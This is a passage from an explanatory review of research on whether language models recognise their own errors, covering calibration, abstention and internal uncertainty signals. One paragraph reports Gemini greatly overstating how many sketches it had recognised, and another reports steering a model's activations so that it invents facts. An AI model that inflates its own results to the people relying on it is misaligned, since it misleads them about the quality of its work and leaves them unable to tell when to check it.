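Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at recognising its errors. It claimed not to know the answers to nearly half of the questions it got wrong, but also to 146 that it got right. If it had abstained on all of these questions, it would have lost about 4.5 right answers for each error it avoided. That trade-off would make sense for questions about drug doses but not for a pub quiz. GPT 5.2 would have lost about 1.2 right answers per error avoided, but it would still have given more than three-quarters of its wrong answers.

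The models' claims about whether they knew the answer matched their results on 82% to 91% of questions. But each model was right so often that always claiming to know would have given a closer match. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure of sensitivity that allows for a tendency to claim knowledge. On this scale, 0 is chance and about 1 is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, GPT 5.2 0.94 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.68.

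These models date from late 2025, so the figures do not show how GPT-6 Astra or its 2026 rivals would do. Trivia is also a familiar kind of task, and a model's record of declining trivia questions may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Training might improve how well models express their confidence. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tried this with ten models whose weights are public. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without writing out any reasoning.

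The researchers measured the accuracy and consistency of a model's answer to each question. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how far it concentrated its probability on one option, whether right or wrong, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete concentration. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is correct and 1% if it isn't.

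Each model first wrote down its chance of answering a question correctly. These estimates were almost unrelated to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. The researchers then trained each model to predict its accuracy through an added output, and the correlation rose to 0.73. Some of the increase may come from the new output rather than the training, since both were introduced together.

The researchers had kept whole topics out of training to test whether the skill carried over. In medicine, for example, they held back ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases. On those topics, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy but at 0.94 with its consistency. Its confidence was high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. The model also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although it scored lower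 than that on many questions.

The result was the opposite in arithmetic, where the held-back topic, multiplication by a single digit, was close to the sums the model had trained on. Confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). So a model could learn to expect its own repeated mistakes, at least on questions like those in its training.

To check whether distance from the training data explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the subjects. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy in arithmetic but tracked consistency in science and medicine. The researchers also measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. As similarity fell, confidence tracked accuracy steadily less and consistency steadily more.

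Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned two separate skills. The first, detecting how settled their own answer was, appeared early in training and carried over to every subject. The second, remembering how well they had done on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer could, took longer to learn and applied only to similar questions. A model has no access to the truth, so on an unfamiliar subject it may be unable to tell whether an answer it is settled on is correct.

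Models usually answer more consistently when they are right, so comparing repeated answers to the same question can reveal many guesses, including the three birthdays. This check misses any error that the model would repeat every time.

The researchers report using small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which they compressed to save memory. The added training left models unable to answer questions, so the researchers applied it only to copies used to predict accuracy. Larger models that reason before answering might learn something more general.

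Park and colleagues were more optimistic about training. They made many copies of a small model with slightly different random changes to its weights, scored how well each copy answered trivia and recognised what it knew, and combined the changes, giving more weight to those from the best copies. Part of the score depended only on right answers, because a model rewarded only for recognising its ignorance could score well by giving wrong answers and saying it did not know. After many rounds, the sensitivity of one 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the commercial models. The gains carried over to other question sets, other languages and invented facts that the model had recently learned.

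The two studies may be compatible. Park's measure doesn't distinguish a model that detects its errors from one that detects how settled its answers are, and it was the second ability that carried over in Yax and colleagues' experiments.

### Signals inside the model and reports outside it

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models "lack metacognition entirely". They write that people can detect errors and withhold judgement, while a model has no internal monitor of its uncertainty and must always produce something. On this view, when a model writes "I'm not sure", it is only producing a likely string of words. They argue from how the systems work and ran no experiment to test the claim.

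Their point about words has some support, since the untrained models in the Yax study wrote estimates that were almost unrelated to their accuracy. But "I don't know" is also an output, so a model that has to produce something can still abstain. The claim that nothing inside a model tracks its uncertainty is also hard to reconcile with the evidence, because Yax and colleagues could still predict consistency from activity halfway through the network, before the model had computed its answer.

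In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues found patterns of activity inside Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguished people, films, cities and songs the model had facts about from ones it didn't. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made a model decline questions it could normally answer, while strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent facts about unfamiliar names.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, but recognising a name suppressed this response. It answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers activated the signal for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

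The mechanism could also fail without interference. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper that he did not write. The researchers suggest that it recognised his name without having learned his papers. People made a similar mistake in Reder and Ritter's experiment, when familiar numbers made them expect to remember the answer to a new sum. Such a signal should help when a name is unfamiliar, but much less when the name is familiar and the question is not.

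Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked whether a model's stated confidence reflects its own abilities or only a general sense of what is hard. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and science. If confidence reflected a model's own abilities, a model that said it could answer a question should have done better on it than one that said it couldn't. The relationship was very weak, averaging 0.037 for one set of general-knowledge questions and 0.072 for a set of mathematics problems, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

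Most of this weak relationship came from some models being better overall. Among models of similar accuracy, it disappeared except on those mathematics problems. There, models trained to reason had often tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could. In comparisons between two such models, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

In another test, the researchers asked GPT-4o the same yes-or-no question 20 times and counted how often it said yes. When they compared a general-knowledge question it got right with one it got wrong, the count was higher for the one it got right 73% of the time. The average of all the models' answers did slightly better, at 75%. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, the gap was wider, with 62% for its own answers and 75% for the average.

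Moran and Whiting exclude solving the problem first because it isn't introspection, but it is a good method for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. A general sense of difficulty is also useful if hard questions look hard. Apparent difficulty was much more weakly related to actual difficulty on questions where the models disagreed with one another. The researchers think the models were responding to surface features such as length and vocabulary. If so, a strange case that looks ordinary would not lower the models' confidence.

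Other studies have found some self-knowledge that is specific to a model. Kadavath and colleagues found that their trained output predicted its own model's successes somewhat better than those of another model of about equal ability. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own responses better than a different model trained on records of the same behaviour could. Both results required special training, and Binder's team found that their method worked on simple tasks but not on harder ones.

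The evidence best fits the view that language models contain useful information about their uncertainty but use it poorly when asked. Moran and Whiting found direct signs of this in a model's answers to legal questions. A simple formula based on the wording of the question and of the model's reasoning, including how often it used words such as "maybe", picked out right answers in 79% of comparisons. The model's own yes-or-no replies did so in 47%, slightly below chance.

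### People and models on the same tasks

Quattrociocchi and colleagues contrast models with people who monitor their own errors, but the comparison has to reflect how well people actually do this. In 2025 Trent Cash and colleagues had people and several chatbots forecast American football games and Oscar winners, guess what sketches showed, and answer questions on trivia and university life. Both the people and the chatbots estimated how well they would do and, after a task, how well they had done.

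The chatbots were largely overconfident, as people often are, but on some tasks their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's did. Liu and colleagues give the football forecasts as an example, but warn that such studies often use fewer than 50 questions.

People were better than the models at revising their estimates after doing a task. In the sketching game, Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 drawings and on average recognised fewer than one. Afterwards it estimated that it had recognised about 14. An operator that overestimated its own performance in this way would not call for help, however badly the work was going.

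People also did better in a 2023 study by Zhangyue Yin and colleagues, which mixed ordinary questions with ones that have no known answer, such as those on which scientists have reached no consensus. GPT-4 scored about 75 out of 100 at identifying the unanswerable questions, and people scored about 85. That gap may have closed since, because some of these abilities have improved quickly. Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer later found that GPT-5 could report how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people could, while the earlier GPT-4o could not.

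Difficulty learning from experience may be a more lasting weakness. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Casey Barkan and others in which leading models predicted their own success better than chance, but their predictions did not improve as they became familiar with the task. Models trained to reason were no better at this than the rest.

None of these comparisons used a kind of task that was new to both people and models. Football games, award ceremonies and trivia all have long records, and unanswerable questions are a familiar part of conversation. A medical test called MetaMedQA comes closer, because some of its questions concern invented concepts. Liu and colleagues list it among the studies in which models failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but it tested only models. The drawings may have been unfamiliar to Gemini, and its self-assessment failed badly on them, but people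 have long experience of guessing what sketches show.

The ARC-AGI-3 games were new to both the people and the models that played them. The scores measure how efficiently each player won, but not whether players could tell when they had misunderstood a game.
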